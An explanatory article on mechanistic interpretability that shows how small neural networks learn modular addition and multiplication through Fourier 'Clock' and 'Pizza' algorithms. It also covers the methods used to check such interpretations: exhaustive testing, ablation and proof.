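# Closed-form and learned algorithms: when a neural network's solution can be written as a short formula and checked

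## What a formula for a network would describe

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from input to output. Researchers try to find that method afterwards through mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. The method is mostly unknown for large models, but for some small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic, researchers have written it as a short formula and checked it.

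Addition modulo 12 is a convenient first task. Take two whole numbers from 0 to 11, add them, and keep the remainder after division by 12, as on a clock face: 9 + 5 gives 2. There are 144 possible pairs. A network with three internal units, or hidden neurons, can get all of them right. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing $s$ for $a+b$, the output is

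$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-11) + 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-12).$$

If $s$ is 11 or less, the last two terms are zero and the output is $s$. If $s$ is 12 or more, they add up to $-12$, and the output is $s-12$.

Someone might call any of three things here "the formula". "The remainder of $a+b$ after division by 12" is the specification, which fixes the correct output for each input but not how to compute it. The displayed line is a formula for the weights, the numbers in the network. "Add, and take off 12 if the sum has reached 12" describes the algorithm. If the network had been trained instead of written by hand, this would be the learned algorithm, the method the network uses, whether or not anyone can state it.

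Two networks can meet the same specification with different weights and different algorithms. A second network could have 144 hidden neurons, one per pair of inputs, with each input number encoded as twelve values, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The neuron for the pair $(i,j)$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i+y_j-1)$, which equals 1 for that pair and 0 for every other, and passes the result to the output for the correct answer. This network's algorithm is to look the answer up in a table. A third method would turn a clock hand by $a$ hours and then by $b$. Networks trained on modular addition do something close to this, using sines and cosines.

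### Closed forms and short programs

Ordinary software has the same gap between specification and algorithm. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) wrote a loop that adds up the whole numbers below a given value $v$ and gave it to two compilers, programs that translate source code into machine instructions. GCC produced a loop that adds the numbers two at a time. Clang replaced the loop with instructions equivalent to the formula $v(v-1)/2$ (for the sum from 1 to $n$, the formula is $n(n+1)/2$). Both versions return the same numbers, but only GCC's does more work as $v$ grows.

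That formula is a closed form, an expression built from a fixed, finite number of standard operations, with no loop or search. Which operations count as standard depends on convention. Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?*, allows arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, but excludes the roots of arbitrary polynomials because most of them have no simple explicit expression. Under that rule, the one real solution of $x+e^x=0$ probably has no closed form, as Chow conjectures. If the Lambert W function is also allowed, the solution is $-W(1)$. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, allow many such special functions in their benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, but forbid unevaluated integrals, infinite series and limits. They note that mathematicians don't universally agree on what "closed form" means.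 For networks, it is sensible to count ReLU as a standard operation, since it only takes the larger of $x$ and 0.

An algorithm can be checked even if it isn't written in closed form. The University of Scranton's *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models* works through a full proof that a loop correctly computes $1+2+\dots+N$. The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that after $j$ passes, the running total equals $1+\dots+j$. This holds at the start, when $j$ and the total are both zero. Each pass raises $j$ by one and adds the new $j$ to the total, so the invariant still holds. The difference $N-j$ shrinks by one each time, so the loop must stop, and it stops when $j=N$. The proof covers every $N$ at once, and it is no harder than proving the closed form $N(N+1)/2$ by induction. Sorting a list is a better example, since a short program does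 it but a closed form would be unwieldy. So a network without a closed form may still have a learned algorithm that someone can state in a few lines and verify.

### Every network is already a formula

A network's weights and wiring diagram are already a formula in the literal sense. In a network made of weighted sums and ReLUs, each ReLU is either on for a given input, and passes its value through, or off, and gives zero. For a fixed pattern of on and off, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which simplifies to a single weighted sum. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu et al., 2018) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region with flat sides, and that the network is exactly linear inside it, up to the last step that turns scores into probabilities. The paper's method, OpenBox, writes out the linear formula for each region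 and the inequalities that bound it.

The three-neuron network for addition modulo 12 has three such regions when its inputs include fractional sums. For a sum $s$, the output is $s$ up to 11, $132-11s$ between 11 and 12, and $s-12$ from 12 on. No whole number lies strictly between 11 and 12, so the steep middle piece causes no errors on whole-number sums.

Such a description is exact but long. Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden neurons to sort points in a plane into two classes. Twenty-two neurons, each on or off, allow about 4.2 million patterns, of which they found only 266. Writing down two linear scores for each of the 266 corresponding regions takes 1,596 numbers, not counting the inequalities that define the boundaries between regions. The network itself has 132 parameters, so the piecewise description is more than ten times as long, and a person who read all of it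 would still have to work out what the pieces have in common.

Depth can make this far worse. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey from 2023, gives an example in which one layer of four ReLUs computes a zigzag with four straight pieces, each running between 0 and 1. A second identical layer turns each piece into a full zigzag, which makes 16 pieces, and $L$ layers make $4^L$. Ten layers, with 40 neurons in all, give 1,048,576 pieces, while a single layer of 40 neurons on the same one-number input can give at most 41. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) shows more generally that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

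These figures describe what a network can do and are a poor guide to what a typical one does. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the growth with a recurrence, in which the number of regions at one layer is the total number of parts into which that layer cuts the previous layer's regions. The growth is exponential if every layer cuts every region into at least two parts, but a network need not do that. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in randomly initialized networks the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In its experiments, trained networks also had far fewer regions than the exponential maximum. Even so, a network with ten thousand neurons may have thousands of regions along one line through its input space. People want a short formula that covers many regions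 at once.

### The parts of a network

A weighted sum followed by a ReLU and a second weighted sum is a small multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Most networks researchers have analyzed in this way contain more than an MLP. Many are transformers, the design behind today's language models.

A transformer first looks up an embedding for each input symbol, a learned list of numbers that represents the symbol. The number 9, for example, might be represented by 128 numbers, none of which has to equal 9. The transformer then keeps a running total, called the residual stream, at each position in the input. As Barez and colleagues explain, the total at any depth is the embedding plus everything the components so far have added, so we can ask what each component contributed.

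Attention and MLPs both add to the vector at each position. Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, a key and a value. The network scores one position's query against the keys of the others, turns the scores into proportions that sum to 1, and adds up the values in those proportions. An MLP then works on each position separately. At the end, the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest one. For addition modulo 12, there would be twelve logits.

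A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, applying the same weights at each step to the new item $x_t$ and its previous state, for example $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t)$. This is a loop, but for a sequence of fixed length one can write out the steps one after another, and the result is again exactly linear on each region. A transformer isn't linear on each region, because attention multiplies internal values by one another and takes exponentials. For inputs of fixed length it is still a finite expression in standard operations, though a very long one.

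### Ways of checking

An interpretation is a human-readable claim about the learned algorithm, tied to identified parts of the network. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes, including when someone alters those parts. Researchers check these claims in several ways, and it helps to distinguish what each check can show about the specification from what it can show about the algorithm.

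The weakest check is agreement on samples. If 1,000 randomly drawn inputs all come out right, one can be about 95% confident that the error rate on inputs of that sort is below 0.3%. Rare failures may remain. The course handout *Reasoning About Code (Hoare Logic)* (2012) notes that tests are useful but cannot prove that code works in every case. Similarly, Wang and colleagues accept a proposed closed form that matches a reference value to as many as 20 digits, but call it a high-confidence conjecture until somebody proves it. Agreement on samples can establish very little about which algorithm the network uses, but a candidate algorithm can be ruled out if it predicts the wrong output or misses the network's characteristic mistakes.

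When there are few enough inputs to run them all, agreement on every input fully settles the specification. Modulo 12 this takes 144 runs, and modulo 113 it takes 12,769. But agreement does not determine the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) illustrates this with the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers for the task. Four sort the list and compare the result with the sequence 1 to 10, and two detect duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy hardly distinguishes them. They then compared the networks' internal values on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The sorting networks scored 0.43 on average among themselves and 0.01 against the counting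 networks.

Identifying the algorithm therefore requires examining the network's internal computation. One way is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of that computation to see how the output changes. Ablating one neuron in each network is enough to distinguish the three-neuron network from the lookup network, although the two agree on every input. Switching off the three-neuron network's second neuron, the one with the offset of $-11$, makes exactly 66 of the 144 answers wrong. These are the cases where the sum is at least 12, as one would expect if this neuron takes part in subtracting 12. Switching off one neuron in the lookup network removes the answer for a single pair.

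Barez and colleagues distinguish between necessity and sufficiency in such experiments. A part is necessary to the extent that performance falls without it (here by 66/144, or 46%), and sufficient to the extent that performance survives when everything else is switched off. The first neuron alone, which outputs the sum, keeps 54% of the answers. They recommend comparing both figures with those for randomly chosen parts of the same size, since breaking almost anything in a network does some damage. Ablation provides no evidence about the specification, and it provides evidence about the algorithm only for the inputs and replacements tested. Sun and Toneva stress that a network that implements a proposed algorithm must match it well, but that a good match doesn't guarantee that the network implements it. Even for XOR, a function of two bits, several incompatible explanations can pass the test.

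Proof is the strongest check on the specification because it can cover inputs that nobody could run. If 12 is replaced by any whole number $m$ above 1 in the three-neuron network, with offsets $-(m-1)$ and $-m$, the same two cases (sum below $m$, sum at least $m$) show that the network adds correctly modulo $m$. Checking this by running every input would take $m^2$ runs for each $m$. Trained weights never have such exact values, so a proof about a trained network also has to show that the remaining errors are too small to change the prediction. A proof that only lists every input and output gives no insight into the algorithm. A compact proof, which guarantees accuracy with far less computation than running every input, has to use some regularity in the weights, so it is also evidence of understanding.

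### What people knew beforehand

How far these checks can go also depends on what investigators can compare the network with. Sometimes they have a target algorithm, the step-by-step method that people expect or want the network to use, and they find it in the network. The clearest examples are networks in which experimenters planted a rule, so they can check an interpretation against a known answer.

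In other cases the specification is not in dispute, but the network learns a different algorithm or one that nobody can state. A network trained to find greatest common divisors learned a different rule. A recurrent network with 432 parameters picks out the second-largest number in a list, and its investigators could not fully explain how. It is easy to test whether such a network gives right answers, but explaining its method requires examining the network itself.

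Sometimes scientists start without a formula. They have trained networks on the motions of planets or the properties of knots, and then looked for a rule that the networks had learned. One tool is symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits given data. It may return only a surrogate formula, which matches the network's outputs or internal values without describing how they arise. Showing that the formula holds for planets or knots therefore requires separate evidence from showing that it describes the network's computation.

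## Modular addition and the formula its weights follow

The clock-hand method of adding modulo a number $p$ comes down to one trigonometric formula. Put the numbers 0 to $p-1$ at equal distances round a circle, so that $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/p$. Turning by $a$ steps and then by $b$ steps ends at the remainder of $a+b$, because full turns change nothing. A network has no hand to turn, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. With $w=2\pi/p$, the school identities for adding angles are

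$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

The four products are the hard part for a network, since the rest is weighted sums. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc.$$

The score is again a weighted sum of the two values the network has just computed, with fixed weights $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$. It is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other answer.

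The hand can also take longer steps. At frequency $k$ it moves $k$ places for each unit, so that $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi ka/p$. The Fourier solution, named after the practice of building functions out of waves, adds up the scores from several frequencies:

$$S(c)=\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

Take $p=5$, $a=3$ and $b=4$. The right answer is 2, and the scores are as follows.

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Sum |
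|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With both frequencies, the right answer leads by 2.5. With $k=1$ alone, it leads candidates 1 and 3 by only 0.69. That is enough for $p=5$, but at $p=113$ the neighbours of the right answer score 0.9985 at $k=1$, so the lead is 0.0015 and a tiny error in the weights could change the prediction. Any other single frequency gives the same lead, because 113 is prime and a different $k$ only changes which wrong answers come close. Adding frequencies widens the lead, since a candidate that nearly matches at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. For $p=113$ there are 56 distinct frequencies, because $k$ and $113-k$ give the same cosine. If a network used them all with equal weight, the right answer would score 56 and every wrong answer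 −0.5.

### Weights written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that carry out this computation in a small MLP. The network has one layer of $N$ hidden neurons, and each neuron squares its weighted sum where the networks described so far apply ReLU. The two input numbers $n$ and $m$ arrive in the same encoding as in the lookup network, so a neuron simply has one weight for each possible value of $n$ and one for each possible value of $m$. Gromov makes these weights waves. Leaving out a constant factor, the score for answer $q$ is

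$$S(q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}n+\varphi^{(1)}_k\Big)+\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}m+\varphi^{(2)}_k\Big)\Big]^2\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}q+\varphi^{(3)}_k\Big).$$

The three $\varphi$s are phases, which set how far each wave is shifted. If $N$ exceeds the number of distinct frequencies, the frequencies repeat with new phases.

The square supplies the products that the angle identities need. Call the three angles in the formula $A$, $B$ and $C$. Then

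$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B),$$

and only $\cos(A+B)$ concerns the sum of the two inputs. Multiplying it by $\cos C$ gives $\tfrac12\cos(A+B-C)$ and a second wave. Written out, the first of these is

$$\tfrac12\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(n+m-q)+\varphi^{(1)}_k+\varphi^{(2)}_k-\varphi^{(3)}_k\Big).$$

Gromov therefore requires $\varphi^{(1)}_k+\varphi^{(2)}_k=\varphi^{(3)}_k$ for every neuron. The phases then drop out of this term, and what remains is half the Fourier score.

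The expansion has eight other terms, with waves in combinations such as $n-m-q$ and $2n+q$, and each contains a leftover phase. Gromov draws $\varphi^{(1)}$ and $\varphi^{(2)}$ at random, so across many neurons these terms are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel. For the right answer, the wanted terms all equal ½ and add up to $N/2$, while a sum of $N$ randomly shifted waves is typically of the order of $\sqrt N$. The signal is therefore 50 against an error of about 10 with 100 neurons, and 5,000 against about 100 with 10,000 neurons. Each wrong answer has its own random error, and in a narrow network one of them will sometimes score higher than the right answer. So Gromov has an exact closed form for the weights, but the network they define only approximates addition, unlike the three-neuron network for addition modulo 12. Its accuracy reaches 100% once the network is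 wide enough. In his experiments the same weights also worked with ReLU at a greater width, though he has no proof for that case.

He then trained networks of this design from random weights, some with plain gradient descent and some with AdamW, a common training method that adapts its step sizes and steadily shrinks the weights. The trained weights were also waves. For each neuron, Gromov computed $\varphi^{(1)}+\varphi^{(2)}-\varphi^{(3)}$ from its measured phases, which his formula sets to zero. The values clustered sharply around zero, more so with AdamW. This is good evidence for the formula because the training objective includes no term for the phases.

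The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the handwritten one. Gromov attributes this to training, which adjusts the phases together so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would by chance. The trained weights were also somewhat less purely periodic than the formula's. The formula gives the form of the trained weights, but one still has to read the particular phases off each network.

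### Five frequencies in a transformer

Gromov chose an architecture that makes the algebra easy. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a transformer, where nobody had a formula for the weights to start from. It had one layer, with four attention heads (attention steps that run side by side) and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this late jump, called grokking, in 2022.

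Nanda and colleagues claim that the trained network uses the Fourier solution, and they offer four lines of evidence, starting with periodicity. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Applied to the embeddings, it showed sizeable waves at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of these, $k=14$, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which the paper calls the key frequencies. Attention and the activations of individual neurons also varied periodically with the inputs. Five frequencies are plenty to distinguish the right answer for this modulus. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.59.

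Periodic values alone don't show that the network adds angles, so Nanda and colleagues also traced the computation from the neurons to the logits. A sum of ten simple pieces, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduces the 113-by-512 matrix connecting them with a residual below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each piece uses one combination of neurons. For the cosine piece at frequency 14, this combination was close to 44.6 times the product of the two inputs' cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of their sines. If the coefficients were equal, it would be exactly a multiple of the cosine of the summed angle, as the identity requires. Across the ten pieces, the predicted wave accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance.

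Of the 512 neurons, 433 had more than 85% of their variance explained by a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, the same form as the products. The outgoing weights of each of these neurons contained almost only that neuron's frequency. These results describe the neurons' output but don't explain how a ReLU multiplies. Later work explained this by likening the layer to a numerical integral. Other researchers disputed whether all such networks use this "Clock" algorithm or sometimes use an alternative called "Pizza".

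The fourth line of evidence is ablation. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When Nanda and colleagues restricted the neurons' output to the ten directions identified in the interpretation, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

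### When the formula does better than the network

The most compact statement of the result is a formula for the logits,

$$\text{logit}(c)\approx\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\alpha_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}.$$

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five coefficients $\alpha_k$ to the network's logits, about 1.44 million values, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer. The formula explains 95% of their variance. When they replaced the logits with the formula's values, the loss on the test pairs fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$.

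Loss here measures how little probability the network assigns to the right answer. The original network assigned wrong answers a combined probability of about one in four million, and the formula assigned them about one in 21 million. Performance improves without the 5% of variance outside the formula, so that variance isn't a hidden second mechanism on which the network's accuracy depends.

A lower loss does not mean a closer description, since an interpretation that captured everything the network computes would leave the loss at $2.4\times10^{-7}$. The formula describes an idealised network that uses the same method without the imperfections, so we can't use it to find where the real network is least certain. It also leaves unexplained 5% of the logit variance, the 79 neurons below the 85% threshold, and a sixth frequency that appears in the embeddings but is little used later on. Replacing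 only the 433 well-described neurons with their polynomials is a gentler substitution that gives a better idea of the fit. It raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to study training. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the key frequencies, and how badly they did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and the key frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its test loss hardly changed. Test loss fell suddenly only after that, while weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, was removing the memorised answers. The network had therefore largely built its adding mechanism before its performance on new pairs improved much.

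They found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. Gromov's networks grokked without any, using plain gradient descent and a different loss function. Whether regularization is needed therefore seems to depend on the setup, even though the final weights are periodic in both cases.

### The same waves in other networks

Work since these two 2023 papers has found the solution in quite different architectures. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113. The network reads $a$, then $b$, then an equals sign, and its state holds 256 numbers. The trained network used six frequencies, and its output matrix needed only 12 directions, two per frequency, to keep full accuracy. The final state matched waves in $a+b$ with relative errors below 2%.

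Rangamani's ablations show how redundant the frequencies are. Removing any single one left at least 99.4% of answers right. Removing three left 87% right, removing four left 28%, and removing all six left 0.885%, or one in 113. Nanda and colleagues found that every key frequency mattered in their transformer, but they measured loss, which can rise a long way before any prediction changes, so a frequency may add to the margin without being needed for the right answer. In the recurrent network's earlier weight matrices, the main directions often mixed several frequencies.

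Diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, are further from the original setting. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, used handwritten letters A to W for the numbers 0 to 22. The model receives pictures of two letters and must draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. When each number always had the same picture, the model used mainly the frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Both the attention proportions and the values that attention adds up contained waves in the input numbers. Attention multiplies the proportions by the values, so the products in the angle identities appeared in the input to the next layer. This is a second way to get these products, besides Gromov's squaring.

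With 256 different pictures per number, the model seemed to do different work in its early and late steps. In the early, noisy steps, its internal values were concentrated on a few frequencies, and this pattern later faded while the model improved the drawing. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave the model a picture of a wrong answer, added varying amounts of noise, and let it continue. With enough noise, it drew the correct letter instead. The minimum noise needed for this correction was closely related to the point at which the frequency pattern faded ($R^2=0.84$).

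### Why training finds waves

One explanation is based on which weights are optimal. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied networks like Gromov's that add $k$ numbers. They looked for the weights that, for a fixed total size, give the largest margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong one. They proved that if the network has at least $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ neurons (448 for two inputs and $p=113$), every neuron in the best solution uses a single frequency, its output phase equals the sum of its input phases, and every frequency is used by at least one neuron. The optimal weights therefore satisfy the phase condition that Gromov chose to make his algebra work. In their experiment with four inputs modulo 47, the trained neurons were almost purely single-frequency and spread nearly evenly over all the frequencies.

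The theorem describes the best weights but does not establish whether training reaches them. It also does not fit the transformer, which used five of the 56 frequencies, or the recurrent network, which used six. Several papers from 2026 study the training process. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the one that starts with a favourable combination of size and phase wins. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyse the strongest terms in the training updates for modular addition and find that, after a Fourier transform, the frequencies evolve almost independently of one another. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory from addition to other ways of combining elements, and its experiments confirm that output phases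 closely match the sums of input phases.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training a network with just one neuron may not produce a single-frequency neuron, and that this failure persists under several versions of the training process. The counterexample doesn't contradict the results for wide networks, because one neuron is far below the width that the margin theorem assumes. But any explanation of why neurons learn single frequencies has to rely on width or on how training starts, not on the task alone.

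### Multiplication is addition after relabelling

Gromov's networks also learned to multiply modulo $p$, but he reported that he had no formula for the weights. Doshi, He and colleagues, including Gromov, gave one in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), using the discrete logarithm. For any prime $p$, there is a number $g$ whose powers run through all the nonzero remainders. Modulo 5, $g=2$ works, since $2^0,2^1,2^2,2^3$ leave remainders 1, 2, 4 and 3. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it, so 3 has logarithm 3 and 4 has logarithm 2. Multiplying 3 by 4 then means adding their logarithms modulo 4, which gives $3+2\equiv 1$, and looking up $2^1=2$. This matches direct multiplication, since 12 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5.

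Replacing each nonzero number $n$ with its discrete logarithm $\log_g n$ turns multiplication modulo $p$ into addition modulo $p-1$. Doshi and colleagues could therefore reuse Gromov's weights, with $\log_g n$ in place of $n$ and $p-1$ in place of $p$. Zero has no logarithm, so it gets its own neuron. They trained a network with 500 neurons to multiply modulo 97, sorted its weights by discrete logarithm, and found the periodic pattern that the formula predicts. They also extended the addition formula to sums of many terms, though the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of terms.

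How transformers multiply remained unclear for longer. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to multiply modulo 97 and found that its embeddings used all frequencies about equally, whereas addition had used only a few. They did not attempt a full formula. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that this apparent difference came from the order in which the analysis lists the numbers. A function that is periodic in the discrete logarithm looks like noise when the numbers are listed in the usual order 1, 2, 3, because that order shuffles the points of the wave.

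Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, keeping all other settings the same as Nanda and colleagues, and analysed it in both orders. The Gini coefficient is near 0 when energy is spread evenly over the frequencies and near 1 when a few frequencies hold nearly all of it.

| | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embeddings | 0.07 | 0.58 |
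| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47 and 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Both columns describe the same network with the same weights, so whether its solution counts as short depends on which functions the formula may use, much as whether a number has a closed form depends on which operations are allowed. The frequencies also have a meaning in number theory. For example, at frequency 56 out of 112, the wave is $+1$ for even logarithms and $-1$ for odd ones, so it shows whether a number is a perfect square modulo 113.

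The case in Nguyen's short workshop paper is weaker than the one for addition because it rests on the frequency patterns. Nguyen reports no ablations and doesn't replace the logits with the formula. The mechanism appeared for ten different primes, but at $p=113$ it appeared in only about 80% of training runs with different random starting weights, and the rest are unexplained. Nguyen also writes that Doshi and colleagues had analysed their networks in the usual order, but they had already reordered the weights by discrete logarithm. The new finding is that a standard ReLU transformer does the same as those networks with only a handful of frequencies.

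An experiment by Furuta and colleagues gives some independent support. They froze the attention and MLP weights from a transformer that had learned addition, then trained only new embeddings and output weights for multiplication. The network learned to multiply, but freezing the embeddings from addition hindered learning. We would expect both results if the two tasks share their central computation and differ in how they label the numbers. The test isn't very reliable, however, because attention and MLP weights from a network that had learned subtraction didn't even help a new network learn subtraction.

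### A function that training does not learn

Gromov noted that the weights of the Fourier solution also work for any function of the form $h(g_1(n)+g_2(m))$ if $h$ is reversible, because one can relabel the inputs by $g_1$ and $g_2$ and the outputs by $h$. Multiplication of nonzero numbers has this form, with logarithms as $g_1$ and $g_2$ and exponentiation as $h$. Doshi and colleagues conjecture that networks generalise on functions of this form, and in their experiments small departures from it could sharply reduce accuracy. A network trained on half of all pairs reached 100% accuracy on the rest for $(4n+m^2)^3$ modulo 97, but only 2.27% when $nm$ was added to the function. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since accuracy was still 72% for $(5n^3+2m^4)^2-m$, which also departs from the form.

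The best-known failure is on the polynomial $n^3+nm^2+m$. Gromov's network never got above 1% accuracy on unseen pairs, about the rate of guessing, even when he trained it on 90% of the table. Furuta and colleagues' transformer didn't generalise on this polynomial either. Training it on $(n+m)^3$ at the same time raised its accuracy, but not to 100%.

This function doesn't have the required form, so no relabelling can turn it into addition. Suppose it equals $h(g_1(n)+g_2(m))$. For $n=0$ the function is $m$, which takes every value once, so $g_2$ and $h$ must both be reversible. Then for any other fixed $n$ the function must also take every value once as $m$ varies. But for $n=1$ it is $1+m^2+m$, which equals 1 for both $m=0$ and $m=-1$.

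A network can still compute it, for example by using one neuron for each pair of inputs to look up the answer. Doshi and colleagues give a more efficient recipe for polynomials of this kind, which computes each term with a multiplication network and then adds the results with an addition network. They tested the recipe on six polynomials that networks fail to learn by training, and the networks with handwritten weights gave the right answer for every pair.

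## Rival explanations of modular addition and group multiplication

A network can compute the Fourier scores for modular addition in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. Both learned to add every pair correctly and placed the numbers on circles, but they seemed to combine the two numbers differently. Researchers have since disagreed about how fundamental this difference is, and there is a similar disagreement about networks that learn to combine permutations.

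### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong and colleagues use the name "Clock" for the method in the previous section, which adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. They attribute the multiplication to attention, although Nanda and colleagues had found the products in the ReLU neurons.

The Pizza algorithm starts with the same two points on a circle but takes their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line through the centre and 2. The midpoint of 0 and 4 lies on the same line, closer to the centre. The numbers 7 and 9 add up to 16, which is also 4 modulo 12, and their midpoint is on this line too, on the other side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 modulo 12 has its midpoint on this line, and each of the other sums has its own line. The network therefore only needs to find the line nearest the midpoint to add two numbers. The points nearest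 to one line form two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the name.

In symbols, with $w=2\pi k/p$ for frequency $k$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The angle is only half of $w(a+b)$, and a negative factor in front moves the point to the far side of the centre. Absolute values deal with both problems, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The two agree exactly at 0°, 45° and 90°, while at 30° the first gives 0.37 and the second 0.5. ReLU easily supplies an absolute value, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates gives roughly $\cos w(a+b)$ times a factor, and doing the same along axes turned by 45° gives the sine. The score for candidate $c$ is then

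$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the Clock's score times a factor that is the same for every candidate. At a single frequency, the factor can't change which answer comes first, but it shrinks the lead when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. Opposite numbers on a clock face are the worst case, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 4 and 10, although the sums are 4 and 2 modulo 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

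### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary learned attention and one with constant attention, which always passes on the two numbers in equal shares. They measured how a small change to each number's embedding affected the logits. In the Pizza, $a$ and $b$ enter only through the sum of their embeddings, so a change to either has the same effect, whereas in the Clock the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$. The average similarity between the two effects was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with learned attention.

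"The Clock and the Pizza" also examines the logit of the right answer, which should depend on $a-b$ in the Pizza but not in the Clock. Its measure, distance irrelevance, is 0 if $a-b$ completely determines this logit and near 1 if $a-b$ hardly matters. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

Finally, they kept one circle in the embeddings and deleted everything else. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of the answers right and failed completely at certain values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The embeddings also contained three weaker circles at double the frequencies, where numbers that are nearly opposite on the original circle are close together. With all six circles,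 accuracy was 100%.

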